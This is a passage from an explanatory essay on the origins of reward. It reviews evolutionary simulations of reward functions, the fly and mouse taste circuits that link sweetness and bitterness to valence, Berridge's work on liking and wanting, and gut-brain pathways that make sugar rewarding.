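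Some constant facts are also impossible for an individual to learn. Kanagawa and Doya (2025) argue in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* that an animal needs an innate fear of predators because it can't learn from its own death. But an inherited reward function reflects past environments, so if the world changes within a few generations, the function can reward the wrong thing, as when an artificial sweetener tastes like sugar.

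The framework keeps the method of learning fixed, although evolution can change that too. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward may be an early stage. In this scenario, mutations occasionally let information other than reward influence how an animal learns. Selection keeps the mutations that help, and over many generations the species depends less on explicit rewards. If this has happened often, the reward function may account for less of an animal's behaviour than the simulations suggest.

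### Can blind selection find good reward functions?

The idea of evolving an animal's standards along with its behaviour is older than the framework. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks, one that chose actions and could learn, and another that evaluated the creature's situation and supplied the learning signal. Singh and colleagues regard this as a forerunner of their work, but object that it had no theoretical framework and that what evolved was closer to a learned reward than a primary one. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argued that learning can make behaviour more adaptive only if the animal has an innate way of evaluating how its actions affect its fitness. They called this a "motivation system" and held that it must evolve together with the behaviour it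 evaluates.

These earlier researchers used simulated evolution, whereas Singh and colleagues tested every function on a list and kept the best. Natural selection can't search that way, because it works on whatever mutations arise in existing animals, and chance also plays a part. The narrow peak in the thirst experiment makes this a serious worry, because evolution might never reach a good reward function even if one exists. Hamidi and Deacon also stress that evolution isn't simply a process of optimisation, and quote Herbert Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to get by but do not, in general, optimise.

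Singh and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require a true optimum. They need only show that agents with some reward functions have an advantage over agents with others, whatever process finds those functions. That is a fair defence of the framework, but it doesn't show that evolution would find the better reward functions.

*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) provides some of that evidence. Niekum replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which repeatedly varies small programs and keeps the more successful ones. In the same hungry-thirsty world, and with the same information about hunger and thirst, the evolved reward function beat the best one from the exhaustive search because it wasn't restricted to a list of preset values. Niekum then added irrelevant inputs, which were random whole numbers between 0 and 4. Progress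 slowed relatively little, which suggests that evolution can pick out the features that matter from a larger set.

Niekum's procedure still compared the agents by a fitness score. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, removed this step. Their agents gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and staying alive. Those with little energy are more likely to die, and those with plenty are more likely to have offspring. A child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, and has to learn its behaviour by reinforcement learning. The function has just two parts:

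$$r = w_{\text{food}} \times \text{food eaten} + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}} \times \text{effort of movement}$$

The weights start at random, so at first some agents find food unpleasant. Over the generations, positive rewards for food evolved, as expected, without anyone selecting the best agents. The weight for movement was less predictable. It sometimes became slightly negative, which resembles fatigue and saves energy, and sometimes strongly positive, which can make agents wastefully active. When the researchers added foods that were poisonous or low in energy, the rewards for these were also less stable than the reward for normal food. Blind selection seems to produce the most important rewards reliably and the rest much less precisely.

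### When evolved rewards look wrong

The 2025 study by Kanagawa and Doya added predators. Each prey animal inherited a reward weight for seeing a predator, and this weight could be negative, like fear, or positive. In three of the five main runs, most of the prey evolved fear. In the other two, most were attracted to predators but had also evolved strong rewards for staying near other prey, which may have protected them well enough. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had wider mouths, which made it easier to catch prey.

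In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a large amount when agents of this kind need 20 to 30 to reproduce. Still, in all five runs the researchers analysed, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. The researchers suspect this happened because food tended to accumulate around the pits. Approaching a pit was dangerous, but it also helped agents find food, and a well-fed agent could survive several falls.

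This result counts against easy evolutionary stories. Anyone reasoning from the harm alone would have predicted aversion and could have explained it convincingly. When the environment and the learner are fully specified, an evolutionary account can yield a prediction that might be false, so it no longer fits every possible reward. But researchers seldom know the ancestral environment or the learning mechanism of real animals in anything like this detail.

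### Who supplies the fitness?

In the original experiments, Singh and colleagues counted each meal as one unit of fitness. The agents never received this score, which affected only which reward functions did well. Nature supplies no such score, but the number of surviving descendants has the same effect without anyone keeping count.

The simulations of birth and death are a fuller answer to the objection because they contain no fitness score. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that fitness in such worlds "simply emerges" from survival and reproduction. The programmers still decide how much energy a meal provides and how much an agent needs to reproduce. Kanagawa and Doya tuned such settings to keep their populations large enough to evolve, and in the version with the most food they could use only 5 of 13 runs because extinctions were so frequent. These choices influence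 which rewards evolve, but they set only the physical conditions of the world and don't specify what the agents will find rewarding.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) also makes survival the only measure of success. His simulated creatures inherit the weights in their reward function from their mothers, revise them from experience, and pass on the revised weights. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its original reward function had encouraged, and responded appropriately to new objects in its environment. Parents' genes do not normally change to reflect what they have learned, so this inheritance is more like one generation handing down its tastes to the next, and the study is weaker evidence about genetic evolution.

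Engineers have also begun to do without a fixed task score. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) use language models to write a changing population of reward functions, and train a new agent on each. A reward function survives if the agent trained on it scores at least as well on it as any other agent in the population, and better than random behaviour. The resulting agents were unusually varied, and their skills were useful for tasks not used in the process. On ten such card-handling tasks, a controller trained for 10,000 rounds to switch between these agents did better than agents trained from scratch for 20,000.

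*Habitats* shows that useful behaviour can come from rewards that nobody designed for a particular task. We can learn less from it about animals, because its rule for survival is based on whether an agent can master a reward, not on whether doing so helps the agent live. An agent could survive in *Habitats* by becoming expert at arranging cards in a pointless pattern, but an animal with equally pointless rewards would probably starve.

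### Does evolution only postpone the question?

Hamidi and Deacon argue that attributing rewards to evolution "only passes the explanatory burden one level deeper", though they find nothing wrong with evolutionary theory itself. Theories based on bodily needs, for example, derive rewards from setpoints, the desired levels of variables such as temperature, and then attribute the setpoints to evolution. But natural selection can act only on things that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't explain how those abilities first arose.

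Hamidi and Deacon look for the end of this chain in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They turn to a theory called autogenesis, in which two chemical processes keep each other going. In one, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules produced along the way assemble into a container that holds the set together. Either process alone would run itself down, but together they can repair damage and eventually reproduce. Hamidi and Deacon consider this the simplest system that can succeed or fail on its own behalf. They acknowledge that this is far from a full theory of human agency, and that they have not shown how such a process could start evolution within a brain.

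The best reply is that a theory of reward doesn't have to go back that far. It has to end Sripada's regress of ever higher-order reward functions, and natural selection does this because it isn't a learner and needs no reward signal. Animals with some critics leave more descendants than animals with others, and nothing has to judge this outcome to be good. Biologists can explain why mice like sugar without explaining how reproduction began, just as they can explain why mice have fur. Hamidi and Deacon's objection has more force against attempts to explain why things matter to an organism at all. Selection can explain why an animal has a critic that favours sugar, but it is less clear that having that critic makes sugar good from the animal's own point of view.

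A more practical gap is that the simulations' programmers supplied the inputs to the reward function ready-made. The thirst penalty depended on a variable already labelled "thirsty", and the evolved fear was a weight on a sensor that already distinguished predators from everything else. Genes have no such labels, so they have to build nerve cells that respond to sugar, or to something that looks like a predator, and connect them to whatever makes an experience good or bad.

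## How does a nervous system turn a taste into a reward?

Taste is the best-understood case of a sensation that becomes a reward, because researchers can follow the signal from the receptors in an animal's mouth almost all the way to its dopamine neurons. Along the way, the nervous system has to process both the taste's identity, such as sweet or bitter, and its valence, which is how good or bad it is. Valence can change while identity stays the same. Someone who has eaten too much cake still recognises the next slice as sweet but no longer finds it appealing. If the brain handles identity and valence separately, some neurons should link "sweet" to "good", and those neurons would be part of the critic.

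Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, describe how one could recognise neurons that turn a taste into a reward. Activating these neurons should attract an animal even to something that tastes bad, and silencing them should weaken its attraction to sweet things. Neither should stop the animal from telling tastes apart. The team looked for these neurons in the fruit fly, whose brain is small enough for researchers to have mapped its individual connections.

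### The fox neurons

The team used 241 strains of fly, each engineered so that red light would activate a different small set of neurons. They put a few flies at a time in a chamber and lit one side for three minutes. If the flies gathered on the lit side, activating those neurons was presumably rewarding. In one strain that did this, the light activated both a cluster of dopamine neurons and a single pair of neurons in the fly's main taste area. More selective strains showed that the pair was responsible, although the dopamine neurons had seemed the obvious cause. Earlier researchers had named the taste-area neurons "fox" without knowing what they did.

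Activating the fox neurons made flies eat more food and drink more water. In another test, flies could feed from two probes containing tasteless jelly, and a light activated the neurons only while they fed from one of them. They ate far more from that one, even when both probes contained 0.5 millimolar quinine, a bitter substance. Activating the sweet-sensing receptor neurons had only a marginal effect on how much of the quinine jelly they ate. But taste and thirst still affected consumption when the fox neurons were activated. At 1 millimolar quinine, activating them no longer increased consumption, and the amount of water the flies drank still depended on how long they had gone without it.

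The silencing experiments are harder to interpret. Flies with silenced fox neurons chose sugar over tasteless jelly as often as other flies did. Christie and colleagues conclude that the flies could still identify sweetness but no longer valued it properly. However, this test measures preference, and a fly that recognised sugar without finding it good would have no reason to choose it. Some other pathway therefore probably carries part of sugar's valence.

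Another result points the same way. The team activated the sweet receptors with light whenever a fly fed from one of the probes, and calculated its preference as

$$\text{preference} = \frac{\text{sips from lit probe} - \text{sips from other probe}}{\text{total sips}}$$

Silencing the fox neurons removed the extra sips but left the preference about the same. To use invented numbers, a normal fly might take 300 sips from the lit probe and 100 from the other, a preference of (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. A fly with silenced fox neurons might take only 60 and 20, which also gives a preference of 0.5.

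The fox neurons therefore seem to supply a large part of sugar's valence, but not all of it. *Overlap and divergence of neural circuits mediating distinct behavioral responses to sugar* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the circuits behind a fly's different innate responses to sugar overlap only partly. The fox study's title also changed to a more cautious claim, from the neurons conferring "valence" on sweetness to their conferring "real-time valence" in the journal version, which AZoLifeSciences' *Fruit Fly Neurons Explain When Food Feels Rewarding* (2026) cites.

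### From sweetness to a teaching signal

A neuron can make a fly eat more without causing it to learn anything. To test whether the fox neurons cause learning, Christie and colleagues gave groups of flies one odour for a minute while activating those neurons, then a different odour without activation. A minute later, the flies gathered around the first odour. They had learned to associate it with the activation of the fox neurons, much as an animal learns that a tone predicts juice.

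The same training failed with the Fdg neurons, which command feeding movements, and with five other types of taste neuron that connect to the fox neurons. The results separate eating from learning:

| What the researchers did | Effect on feeding | Effect on odour learning |
|---|---|---|
| Activated the fox neurons | More | Flies preferred the odour |
| Activated the Fdg neurons | More | None |
| Activated the fox neurons and blocked dopamine neurons | More | None |
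| Activated the sweet receptors | More | Flies preferred the odour |
| Activated the sweet receptors and silenced the fox neurons | No increase | Much weaker |

The cells blocked in the third row belong to a group of dopamine neurons that connect to the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre. When these cells were blocked, activating the fox neurons still made flies eat more, but the flies learned nothing about the odour. So the signal seems to divide after the fox neurons, with one branch leading to feeding and another, through dopamine, to learning.

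The map of the fly's brain shows eleven pairs of neurons that carry signals upwards from the fox neurons, three of which connect directly to the dopamine neurons. In dissected brains, activating the fox neurons made the dopamine neurons respond. The evidence for the complete sequence, from sweet receptors through the fox neurons to dopamine, comes from a computer simulation of the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total gets high enough. Stimulating the model's sweet receptors activated its dopamine neurons, and silencing its fox neurons almost completely prevented this. The behavioural results in the last row of the table support the simulated route, although the learning experiments used light on the receptors instead of real sugar.

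The fox neurons are a better candidate for Schultz's "reward retina" than the dopamine neurons he used the phrase for. They lie close to the sensory input, and calling their activity rewarding is not circular, because that activity affects where a fly goes, how much it eats and which odours it learns to approach. But the experiments covered only taste, and Christie and colleagues leave open whether the neurons receive other kinds of input.

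More recent maps suggest that this kind of funnel is common in the fly. The Champalimaud Foundation's *The blueprint for taste* (2026) describes a wiring diagram of about 166,700 neurons, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. A fly has taste receptors on its legs, wings and mouthparts and inside its throat, and signals of similar valence from all these places tend to converge on the same circuits. The circuits also preserve information about where the taste came from, so something good on a leg can make the fly stop walking, while something good in its throat affects swallowing. However, the Brown Daily Herald (2026) reports on a pair of neurons that respond to both sweet and bitter, so good and bad tastes are not entirely separate. These neurons may help a fly weigh up food that is both sweet and bitter.

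### Sweet and bitter in the mouse

A mouse's tongue has separate receptor cells for sweet and bitter. Their signals pass through a cluster of nerve cells near the ear, then two stations in the brainstem, then the thalamus in the middle of the brain, before reaching the taste cortex. Sweet and bitter activate separate areas of the taste cortex, according to Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University.

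Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, traced the connections from these fields by making the neurons of the sweet field glow green and those of the bitter field glow red. Both fields sent fibres to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is important for emotion. Most fibres from the sweet field ended in the front of the basolateral amygdala, while most from the bitter field ended in the central amygdala.

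The team then gave thirsty mice plain water and activated the fibres with a laser only when a mouse licked. Activating the sweet fibres greatly increased licking, and activating the bitter fibres nearly stopped it. A drug that blocked signalling within the amygdala abolished both effects, so they did not come from other areas those neurons reach. Strong stimulation could override a real taste. Mice rejected a sweet solution when the laser activated the bitter fibres, and they drank a bitter one more readily when it activated the sweet fibres.

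Wang and colleagues used a better test of taste identification than the fly researchers had. They trained mice to sample a drop from a central spout and then report what it was, for example by going left for sweet and right for bitter or plain water. A correct answer earned water, so a mouse had a reason to identify the drop whether or not it liked the taste. After 20 to 30 sessions, the mice were right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers silenced the amygdala, the mice lost most of their attraction to sweet solutions and their aversion to bitter ones, but they identified both as accurately as before. Silencing the amygdala also made no difference in another version of the test, where mice had to go against their natural tendency by licking after a bitter taste and holding back after a sweet one.

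This is strong evidence that identity and valence depend on partly separate circuits, but it doesn't show that the amygdala is the only source of valence. With the amygdala silenced, the mice still reacted slightly to sweet and bitter solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the brainstem, because rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the higher brain still react to tastes. Fu, Minokoshi and Nakajima (2021), in *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*, describe brainstem neurons that respond selectively to sweetness and promote licking, and *A bottom-up reward pathway mediated by somatostatin neurons* cites evidence that separate groups of cells in the same region respond to attractive and unpleasant tastes. A mouse probably evaluates sugar at several levels of its brain.

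### Mice with rewired tongues

All of this depends on each receptor cell connecting to the right nerve. Taste cells live for only 5 to 20 days, so the tongue keeps replacing them, and every new sweet cell must connect to a sweet nerve. In *Rewiring the taste system*, Lee, Macpherson and colleagues (2017) found some of the molecules that guide these connections. Bitter cells make a protein called semaphorin 3A, whose gene is more than 100 times as active in them as in other taste cells. Sweet cells make a related protein, semaphorin 7A.

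The researchers then put the molecules in the wrong cells. When sweet cells also made semaphorin 3A, bitter nerve cells connected to them, and the share of nerve cells that responded to both tastes rose from about 3% to over 20%. In a strain that also lacked working semaphorin 3A in its bitter cells, 70% of the nerve cells that responded to bitter also responded to other tastes. These mice could not tell moderately bitter water from plain water.

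In another strain, the bitter cells made the molecule that sweet cells normally make, so bitter cells connected to sweet nerves. The Kavli Foundation's *How the Tongue Keeps Its Tastes Straight* quotes Lee as saying that these mice "did not avoid the bitter water". That falls short of seeking it out, presumably because many of their bitter nerves still worked normally. In 2005, the same laboratories had produced a more complete reversal by giving mice's sweet cells a receptor for a bitter substance and leaving the connections alone. Those mice became strongly attracted to the substance.

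A berry protein called miraculin has a similar effect without genetic engineering. It makes sour things taste sweet to people by causing acids to stimulate the sweet receptor. *Neuroscience of taste* (Hellekant, 2024) reports that marmosets drank more than twice as much of some sour solutions after miraculin had coated their tongues. Recordings from single nerve fibres showed that acids now strongly activated the sweet fibres, while the sour fibres' response did not change significantly.

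In each case, a substance became more attractive, or less unpleasant, because it activated a different nerve, although its chemistry stayed the same. This partly explains what the evolutionary simulations left unexplained when their programmers supplied ready-made inputs such as "thirsty". Genes can specify a receptor that fits sugar and a guidance molecule that leads the right nerve to the cell carrying that receptor. The other end of the nerve can connect to circuits for approach and learning, so the genes do not need ready-made labels.

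Evolution can also alter those later connections. *Drosophila sechellia* feeds on noni fruit and is less attracted to sweetness than its relative, the common fruit fly. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) describes a study that found changes in how the *D. sechellia* brain processes taste. The finding challenges biologists' earlier view that changes in the fly's taste receptors were enough to explain its diet.

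### Is the map in the cortex fixed?

Zuker's laboratory describes the sweet and bitter fields as hardwired, but other researchers doubt that the taste cortex contains a map of tastes. Yiannakas and Rosenblum (2017), in *The Insula and Taste Learning*, review recordings from rats in which different tastes activated overlapping areas, and a later study of mice that found no apparent arrangement by taste in the part of the cortex it examined. Differences in species, method and the exact area recorded may explain some of the disagreement. Researchers have also long disagreed about the nerves that lead to the brain. *Recognizing Taste* (2019) notes that even the earliest recordings from single fibres found some that responded to one taste and others that responded to several.

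Learning can also change the cortical response. In one experiment that Yiannakas and Rosenblum describe, researchers taught rats to avoid saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Saccharin then produced a pattern of cortical activity resembling the pattern for quinine, which is bitter. When the rats lost their aversion, the pattern changed back. This suggests that the activity represents more than a taste's identity, since the rats had learned that saccharin was bad, not that it was bitter.

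The amygdala appears to be one source of this information about valence. In *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) disturbed the fibres that run from a rat's amygdala back to its taste cortex, which weakened the cortical activity related to how good a taste was. In *LTD at amygdalocortical synapses as a novel mechanism for hedonic learning*, researchers repeatedly stimulated the same pathway just after animals had tasted sugar, without making them ill, and this was enough to remove their preference for sugar water over plain water. Signals therefore travel both ways between the cortex and the amygdala, and it is too simple to assign identity strictly to the cortex and valence to the amygdala.

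None of this rules out an innate starting point. Yiannakas and Rosenblum report that rats with extensive damage to the taste cortex still responded normally to sugar and quinine, but lost an aversion to salt they had learned before the operation. Later work found that very large lesions also affected the response to quinine. The innate valence of sweet and bitter may therefore depend mostly on circuits outside the cortex, while the cortex helps to revise it. If so, the dispute over the map matters less for the origin of reward than it seems to.

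Even innate valence can change a good deal with experience. In *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice*, Hamada, Mikami and colleagues (2023) gave young mice only a quinine solution to drink for three weeks after weaning. The mice later showed less aversion to it than mice raised on water. People who come to enjoy coffee or beer go through something similar.

### A comparison with smell

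Some smells also attract or repel animals that have never encountered them. In mice, these reactions depend on the posterolateral cortical amygdala. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) recorded 345 neurons there while mice smelled two attractive, two neutral and two unpleasant odours. The neurons' response to peanut oil, one of the attractive odours, was no more similar to their response to the other attractive odour than to their response to a predator's smell. It would have been more similar if the neurons represented valence. A computer could identify the odour from the combined activity of many neurons, but it confused odours of the same valence no more often than odours of different valence.

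Yet when Howe and colleagues activated neurons at the front of the area, mice moved away, and when they activated neurons at the back, mice approached. The neurons at the front connect mainly to another part of the amygdala, and those at the back to the nucleus accumbens. Valence here seems to depend on where the signals go. Someone who recorded the area's activity without knowing its connections could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with good and bad.

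The mice were held by the head during the recordings and did not reliably react to the odours as good or bad, so the relevant signals may have been weaker than usual. Flies may also handle smells differently. Someya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct circuit motifs evaluate opposing innate values of odors*, recorded from nearly every neuron in the fly's higher smell areas and found that separate neurons represented attractive and unpleasant odours. Animals have apparently evolved more than one way of connecting a sensation to a valence.

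### Liking and wanting

All these experiments judge valence by what an animal does, such as how much it drinks or where it goes. Since the late 1980s, Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued that such behaviour reflects a mix of liking, the pleasure of an outcome, and wanting, the motivation to get it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette intensely and then hardly enjoy it.

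Berridge measured liking separately by using facial reactions. As Hamada and colleagues describe, newborn babies suck their lips and raise the corners of their mouths when they taste something sweet, and wrinkle their noses and grimace at something bitter. Rats and mice stick out their tongues rhythmically for sweet tastes, and gape and rub their chins for bitter quinine. An experimenter can put a solution into a rat's mouth through a thin tube and count these movements. Because the rat doesn't have to seek the solution, or even decide to drink it, its reaction should depend little on wanting.

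A rat's facial reactions to a taste depend on its hunger as well as the taste itself. Fu and colleagues cite Berridge's finding that rats reacted more positively to the same mixture of sugar and quinine after 48 hours without food. But these reactions don't directly measure pleasure. Rats can produce them with the brainstem alone, and few scientists would take that as proof of conscious enjoyment. Berridge often puts "liking" in quotation marks to show that he means the measurable reaction, which may or may not come with a feeling.

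Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used this measure to test the popular idea that dopamine produces pleasure. They used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the main target areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But their faces reacted to sugar placed in their mouths as positively as those of healthy rats, and they still gaped at quinine. They still liked sweet tastes even though they no longer wanted food. Conversely, mutant mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward, but their facial reactions to sugar were no more positive than normal.

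Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, can increase liking, but only in a few small places that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. One, in the nucleus accumbens, is about a cubic millimetre in a rat. When Susana Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug there, rats reacted much more positively to sugar. In most of the surrounding tissue, the same drug made rats eat more without increasing their positive reactions. A second hotspot is in the neighbouring ventral pallidum, where damage can make rats react to sugar with disgust. The hotspots seem to amplify or maintain the pleasure of a taste rather than create it, because simple reactions to sweetness persist without them.

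### Which of them is the reward in learning theory?

In terms of the temporal-difference equation, liking looks more like the reward signal, *r*, and wanting more like value, *V*. Liking occurs when sugar reaches the tongue, even if the sugar is fully expected, whereas a prediction error would vanish in that case. A cue can trigger wanting earlier, before any food appears. Wanting doesn't match *V* perfectly, because it can also rise suddenly when the body changes, before the animal can learn anything new.

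Liking need not be the teaching signal. If it were, and if learning depended on dopamine in the way the theory proposes, rats without dopamine would enjoy sugar but fail to learn where to find it. This is hard to test because these rats aren't motivated to seek food, so one that makes no effort to get it may or may not have learned where it is. Berridge and Robinson found that such rats could still learn that a sweet taste led to illness, and then reacted to it with disgust. Some learning about good and bad evidently needs very little dopamine.

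Liking and the teaching signal could also both result from the same earlier assessment, without either causing the other. The fox neurons suggest this possibility because, in the fly, one assessment of sugar leads to feeding by one route and to learning by another, and researchers can block the learning while the feeding continues. If mammals have a similar arrangement, a rat's positive reaction would be good evidence that its critic had rated the sugar as good, but it would not be the signal that trains the rat. This is speculative, because flies have no facial reactions that would allow the same test of liking, and nobody has shown that activating the fox neurons feels like anything to a fly.

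Liking is still a better guide to *r* than wanting, because an experimenter who measured only wanting might mistake a strong craving for a large reward. But if Schultz is right to doubt that his monkeys enjoy every drop of water, the reward signal may sometimes operate with little or no pleasure.

### How far does fixed wiring go?

Juechems and Summerfield argue that an animal has to work out for itself how good its sensations are. For sweet and bitter tastes, much of that evaluation is built in before the animal has tasted anything. A newborn's sweet receptors already connect to circuits that produce approach, positive facial reactions and, probably, a teaching signal, so it doesn't need to infer that sugar is good. Evolution explains why those connections exist, and the experiments on flies and mice show in some detail how they work. The reward paradox has a more complete answer for these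 tastes than for any other kind of reward.

It works so well partly because a receptor can detect sugar, and sweetness was a fairly reliable sign of energy for most of evolutionary history. No receptor could detect friendship or a good salary in the same way.

The wiring gives a taste its initial valence, but even for sugar, the critic must also receive information from the rest of the body. With only a fixed connection from "sweet" to "good", the tenth spoonful of sugar would be as rewarding as the first, and a sweetener without calories would be as rewarding as real sugar. But hunger changes how good a taste is, and mice with a defect in sweet taste still come to prefer sugar water, apparently because of what happens after they swallow it.

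## Does reward follow the sensation or the body's need?

Sweetness and energy come together in ordinary food, so watching an animal eat sugar can't show which of them is the reward. The critic might respond to the taste itself, in which case energy would matter only as the reason evolution made sweetness rewarding. Or it might respond to the relief of a bodily need, and sweetness would be rewarding only because it predicts that relief. Many psychologists in the 1940s held the second view. One of its attractions is that evolution wouldn't have to specify a separate reward for every useful substance, because anything that met a need would be rewarding.

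To separate the effects of sensation and need, researchers have given animals a taste that brings no benefit to the body, or provided the benefit while bypassing taste. They have also kept the stimulus the same and changed the state of the body.

### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to run a maze for a saccharin solution, even though it did not relieve their hunger. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) recounts that some strains of mice are also strongly attracted to saccharin, and that this attraction helped several research groups identify the sweet receptor in 2001.

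These results rule out the simplest version of the need theory, in which an outcome rewards an animal only if it relieves a current need. A supporter could reply that saccharin is a learned reward, since rats drink sweetish milk as pups and have many chances to connect sweetness with energy. But the wiring for sweetness is innate, so learning is unlikely to explain all of the attraction. Von Molitor and colleagues cite evidence that even a human fetus prefers sweet compounds in the fluid around it.

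In a more plausible version of the need theory, an animal's response to saccharin is a mistake. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, suggest that an animal uses taste to estimate how much good a food will do, and that saccharin makes the estimate too high. On this account, the reward still concerns the body's needs, but the animal gets it before the food has affected them. Unlike the pure sensation theory, this account predicts that the body should have some way of detecting that the estimate was wrong.

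### Food and water that bypass the mouth

Keramati and Gutkin also describe an experiment in which researchers trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, which they drank normally. The researchers then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key gave one group water to drink, while for the other group it sent the same amount through a tube directly into the stomach.

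The first group soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked less and less as their thirst faded. The second group never switched to it, although every peck would have relieved their thirst. In a further test, the researchers gave different groups different proportions of their water by the two routes, and all stopped after about the same total amount. Water in the stomach therefore satisfied the birds as much as water delivered by the other route, but it did not train them to peck the yellow key.

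Timing could also explain this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that reward follows sensation. Water reaches the mouth immediately after a peck, but water in the stomach takes a while to affect the body. A bird might find the relief rewarding and still fail to connect it with a peck it made minutes earlier. The experiment therefore shows that relief of thirst was not effective for training the birds under these conditions, but it doesn't show that relief isn't rewarding.

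The results with food are different. Keramati and Gutkin report that food injected into a vein is not rewarding, and that food delivered to the stomach is unrewarding "in some cases". It was rewarding in a 1952 experiment by Neal Miller and Marion Kessen, in which hungry rats learned to choose the side of a T-shaped maze where a tube delivered milk rather than salt water to the stomach. Rats that drank the milk learned faster. So food can train an animal without passing through its mouth, though taste helps.

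In the reverse experiment, food passes through the mouth but doesn't stay in the body. Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, describe hungry rats that eat for hours because everything they swallow drains out through an opening in the stomach. Putting a little food into the small intestine makes them stop eating and show the usual signs of satisfaction. Evidently, taste can keep an animal eating, but the signal to stop comes from further down the digestive tract.

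### Sugar that mice cannot taste

The most detailed work on reward from the gut comes from Charles Zuker's laboratory. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between glucose and the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, at about equally attractive concentrations. At first the mice drank both at similar rates. Their preference shifted within a day, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the sugar.

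Mice without a working sweet receptor made the same switch. The researchers gave them sucrose (table sugar) and a weaker solution of acesulfame K, because that sweetener also tastes bitter and these mice could not taste the sweetness that normally masks the bitterness. Since sugar did not taste sweet to them, they must have recognised the sugar bottle by something else, such as its position, and learned that drinking from it was worthwhile.

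Tan and colleagues traced the signal along the vagus nerve, which connects the organs of the chest and abdomen with the brainstem. Sugar in a mouse's intestine activated a group of neurons in the brainstem, even when it was delivered to the intestine by tube. Sweetener did not activate them, and cutting the vagus nerve stopped the response to sugar. The team also recorded from the cell bodies of the vagus nerve. Of about 200 neurons that responded to glucose in the intestine, fewer than 1% responded to the sweetener.

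To test whether this pathway causes the preference, the team used a toxin to silence the brainstem neurons that had responded to sugar. The treated mice still preferred both glucose and sweetener to plain water, so sweetness still attracted them, but they never came to prefer the sugar to the sweetener. Unlike silencing the amygdala, silencing these neurons prevented only the preference that mice learn from sugar's effects in the gut.

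Activating the neurons had the opposite effect. Mice chose between cherry and grape drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and took only 18% of their drink from the less sweet one. The researchers then added a drug to the less sweet drink to activate the brainstem neurons, which they had engineered to respond to it. After 48 hours of drinking this mixture, the mice took 61% of their drink from the less sweet one. In mice without the engineered neurons, the share hardly changed (19% before and 21% after).

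Sugar in the gut therefore counts as a primary reward, and so does fat. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) reports that fat also drives preference through the connection between gut and brain. Tan and colleagues left open which cells in the intestine detect the sugar. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) attributes the preference to a specialised type of cell in the gut lining. Berthoud and colleagues explain that some cells of this lining have extensions that pass signals directly to the endings of the vagus nerve, which is faster than sending hormones through the blood. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mice, glucose in the intestine activated even the frontal cortex through the vagus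 nerve and dopamine.

Much less is known about people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review from October 2026, accepts that sweetness and calories provide separate reinforcing signals in rodents, but finds no proof that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

### Does the gut detect energy or only sugar?

The gut, like the tongue, relies on sensors, and these can respond to a molecule that doesn't meet the body's need. Tan and colleagues gave mice MDG, a molecule so similar to glucose that the same transporter in the intestinal wall carries it, although the body can't burn it for energy. The mice came to prefer MDG to the sweetener, just as they did glucose. Fructose provides energy, but that transporter doesn't carry it. It activated few of the vagal neurons that responded to glucose, and mice did not develop a preference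 for it. The team concluded that the pathway responds to the sugar molecule itself, not its calories.

An earlier experiment suggests this is only part of the answer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, compared glucose with MDG. They fitted hungry mice with stomach tubes and gave them two flavoured drinks, both with the same calorie-free sweetener. Licking one flavour triggered an infusion of glucose into the stomach, and licking the other, offered on different days, triggered an infusion of MDG. After eight days, the mice chose between the flavours for five minutes with no infusions.

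| Infusions paired with the two flavours | Preference for the first flavour before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 12% glucose and 12% MDG | 43% | 92% |
| 8% glucose and 8% MDG | 41% | 67% |
| Water with both | 46% | 46% |

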